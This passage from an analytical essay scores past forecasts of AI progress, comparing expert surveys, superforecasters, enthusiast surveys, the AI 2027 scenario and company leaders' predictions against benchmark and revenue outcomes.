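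The result slightly favours the experts. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their own version of HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and probably about 11% by 2026. That implies about an 89% chance that it would not arrive by 2026, compared with the public's 50%. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the experts' by odds of 89 to 50, or about 1.8 to 1. This ratio slightly overstates the experts' advantage, because their stricter definition made HLMI less likely to arrive in time.

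## How accurate have the forecasts made since 2022 been?

Levermore's scoring made the 2016 round of ESPAI look fairly accurate about how many narrow milestones AI would reach. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts put the same 32 milestones, in the same words, to a new sample of researchers. The new respondents had seen six more years of progress but did worse. In Alexander's comparison of the two rounds, the median date was later in 2022 for 27 of the 32 milestones, including some that AI had already reached.

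| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
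| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |

In 2019 an AI called Pluribus beat human players at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion. All three people who judged the milestones agreed that this met the poker milestone. In 2022, the median respondent thought the milestone was still five years away.

The count of 27 makes the change look bigger than it was. Eight of those milestones moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027, so the wait respondents expected fell from ten years to five. But for seven others, the expected wait stayed the same or grew, even though six years had passed.

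The 2022 respondents may have read the milestones strictly, since winning a tournament with thousands of entrants is different from beating a few professionals. But the 2016 respondents read the same words and expected success within three years, so respondents would have had to become stricter between the two surveys. They could have if researchers who knew about Pluribus assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done, so the question must mean something harder.

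ChatGPT allows a test of this idea. It came out about three months after the survey ended, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones. Those five couldn't have looked like trick questions, because AI had not yet reached them when people answered. Even so, the median predicted waits were between four and ten years. Since "feasible" meant achievable within a year, the right answer for all five was zero years. Some respondents probably ignored that definition and gave the date when they expected to see the task done, but this would explain an error of only about a year.

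Inattention and lack of knowledge explain more. The median forecast for poker was five years, so at least half of the respondents thought it would take that long or longer. A computer vision specialist may never have heard of the poker program Pluribus and had little reason to look it up for a survey.

The medians also look like quick guesses. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Alexander suggests that people choose a wait that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever year it is. Across all the milestones, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years in the six years between the surveys, whereas they would have moved by six years if respondents had kept the same waits and not at all if they had kept the same dates. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because waits of that length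 happened to match the pace of progress in the following years.

Respondents did take some recent developments into account. They moved their forecast for the Putnam milestone 24 years earlier, and the new date was only about two years too late. They also moved their forecast for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal from 2066 to 2037.

Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 round that had arrived early and none that had arrived on time or late. But he published this count in June 2023, and the earliest median date in that round was 2024, so no forecast could yet have turned out too optimistic. It is more telling that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If they had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving that soon, they should have expected about three to do so.

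### The scored forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place between June and October 2022. The organisers asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to make forecasts and try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

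AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 about how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) lists the questions, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The table combines these results with forecasts from LEAP and *AI 2027*. For the tournament, the first figure is from superforecasters and the second is from experts.

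| Forecast | Question | Predicted | Outcome | Date of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then | 2.3%; 8.6% | Happened | July 2025 |
| 2022 tournament | The score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3%; 21.4% | Happened | By mid-2025 |
| 2022 tournament | The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2%; 25% | Happened | By mid-2025 |
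| 2022 tournament | The score AI reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1%; 43.5% | Happened | By mid-2025 |
| 2022 tournament | Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50; $3.50 | $7.50 | 2024 |
| 2022 tournament | Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32; 0.60 | 0.01 | 2024 |
| AI Digest | RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | End of 2025 |
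| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | End of 2025 |
| AI Digest | Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | End of 2025 |
| AI Digest | OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | End of 2025 |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | End of 2025 |
| AI Digest | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | End of 2025 |
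| AI Digest | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | End of 2025 |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Soon after December 2025 |
| LEAP experts | 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours so far | May 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Mid-2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | End of 2025 |
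| *AI 2027* | Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Happened later | October 2025 |

In the tournament, superforecasters expected less change than experts on all six questions in the table. This made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The educated members of the public who also took part did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the main participants.

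The AI questions alone favour the experts. Suppose a reader had started with equal trust in both groups. If the four questions were independent, she would multiply the probabilities each group gave to what happened and compare the products:

(0.086 × 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435) / (0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201) ≈ 65.

That would be odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But the same improvements in AI models affected all four results, so they are closer to one test than to four. The typical ratio for a single question is 2.8 to 1, and reasonable odds are somewhere between that and 65 to 1.

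Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

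### Enthusiasts who were nearly right

Respondents to the AI Digest survey mostly found it through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected AI to be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI respondents expect HLMI. The AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts for 2025 were good, and only the one for Cybench was off by as much as 20 points.

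The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two groups of forecasters made opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, compared with a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it, so the survey would have greatly underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath if it had closed in mid-December.

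Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They forecast that a single model would solve 88% of the problems, but only 87% had been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81%) contained it, almost exactly the share that good calibration requires. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges did.

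The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey gave respondents an old starting figure. It told them that the three companies' combined revenue was $4.7 billion a year, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, and the actual factor was 4.75. The miss therefore splits into two nearly equal parts:

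(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9.

Respondents really did underestimate growth, but nearly half of the miss was in the question.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AI Digest expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes.

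### LEAP's first results

LEAP's panelists were less optimistic than the AI Digest respondents. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

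The set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14% would have been about two. A model that typically solves 14% of such problems would still get five or more right about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. The question also uses the best score on any set of problems, so luck can only raise the result. The forecast was probably too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much.

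Experts made the time-horizon forecast in the spring of 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.18 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is in line with METR's trend since 2019 rather than its much faster recent trend. A doubling every four months would have brought the horizon to about 6.4 hours.

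The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, three days before the survey closed, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam later gave a figure of four hours for the same model, which would already exceed the forecast. Some panelists may have seen METR's result before they answered, in which case the panel's median would have been even lower without it.

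### Grading *AI 2027*

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. In early 2026 they compared 2025 with their scenario and concluded that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, as described in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). If the scenario places an event T months after its publication and the pace is r, the event will arrive after

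T / r months.

In the scenario, AI takes over AI research from January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027. The forecasters also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and adjusting for this moved their estimate to mid-2028.

The 65% figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The forecasters gave each category equal weight so that computing wouldn't dominate. Giving each prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

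The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast one uses. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The forecast of how much AI speeds up software research got the lowest grade. One of the graders, replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. The low grade therefore mostly reflects a mistake about the starting point rather than the rate of change.

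By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for their forecasts. This rise does not necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because they had dropped the old predictions about benchmarks for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench that was far off, and those about computing power for late 2025. They also judged that the scenario was wrong about China, whose government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects into one. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which a survey showed had not risen.

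A pace of 65% or 75% suggests that the path described in *AI 2027* was too fast for its first year. This isn't a failed forecast in the usual sense, because *AI 2027* described a single path and its writers' median dates were later. The same writers also tended to overpredict in the AI Digest survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

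### Predictions by company leaders

Few statements by company heads are precise enough to score. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. For software in general, that was far too early. That autumn, he said it had come true inside Anthropic, but outsiders couldn't check this, and his original statement hadn't specified whose code he meant. His Davos prediction of "2026 or 2027" runs until the end of 2027.

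Companies seem to be better at forecasting their own finances. In September 2024, OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. Its annualized revenue rose from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to about $20 billion a year later. Total revenue for 2025 was therefore about $11.2 billion if it grew by the same percentage every month, or about $12.8 billion if it grew by the same dollar amount, both close to the projection.

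Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", a forecast that sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. On a similar but stricter question with a deadline, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees will each report a value of $10 billion by the end of 2032.

### Do the errors run one way?

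Since 2022, general panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. AI enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025 were about right, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. The general panels' underestimates are therefore not a good reason to move Kokotajlo's dates earlier.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been both too high and too low. Revenue grew faster than the AI Digest survey's respondents or *AI 2027* predicted. Public concern grew much more slowly than the respondents predicted, and the leading company reached a value of $500 billion four months later than in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI suspects that people forecast these effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate.

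Some forecasting errors are not about the speed of progress. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) counts one clear miss in Aschenbrenner's essays, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade.

Early results also exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. Suppose a panel makes 20 forecasts for the end of 2030, and half of the outcomes will eventually be higher than its medians. By 2028, AI might have passed six of those medians. None of the other forecasts can yet be called too high, because AI still has two years to reach them. A check in 2028 would find six underestimates and no overestimates, even though the panel is unbiased. LiveCodeBench Pro is an example, as were Alexander's nine early milestones.

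Writers also repeat the most striking numbers. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to the Olympiad result is one answer out of 38, and few people quote the same group's forecast for hydrogen. A complete record is more useful. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions for each coming year and then grades them all. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These grades are the report's own, and because its predictions don't carry probabilities, the 48% success rate could reflect either poor forecasting or bold predictions.

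### Mathematical results in 2026

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. These famous problems each carry a $1 million prize. ESPAI also asked when AI will be able to solve long-standing problems of this kind.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the problems. The claim remains unverified, so neither forecast has been settled. OpenAI has warned that its mathematical results may contain errors when it hasn't put them into a form a computer can check. A prize would take longer, because the rules require publication followed by two years in which mathematicians come to accept the proof.

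Even relatively easy questions about mathematics have been hard to settle. In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). By the middle of the year, after news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster concluded that the prediction had failed, but then looked more closely and found the result more ambiguous.

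If mathematicians confirm a solution from 2026, LEAP's experts will have been surprised, but not absurdly wrong. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the annual chance is constant, which implies a little under a 10% chance of an event this early. The forecast would still earn a good Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, since it is scored only on whether the event happens by 2040.

### From benchmarks to HLMI

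When AI beats a benchmark forecast, many people conclude that dates for HLMI must be too late. How far the date should move depends on how strongly the forecaster had linked the two. By the usual rule for updating on evidence,

new odds = old odds × P(fast result if HLMI comes early) / P(fast result if HLMI comes late).

Ines gives HLMI a 50% chance by the end of 2045, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose she thinks a fast result on some benchmark has a 60% chance if HLMI comes by then and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the fast result would raise her odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If she instead thought the chances were 50% and 45%, her probability would rise only to 53%.

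The second view is reasonable because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. Erdil could still expect fast progress on benchmarks if he thinks high scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing all human work.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's HLMI dates to the other's.

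A good result on a task that the two groups disagree about would be more informative. If by 2028 a robot could clean any kitchen it was put in, people who expect HLMI in the second half of the century would have to explain why they hadn't predicted it, which they don't have to do for a high score on FrontierMath.
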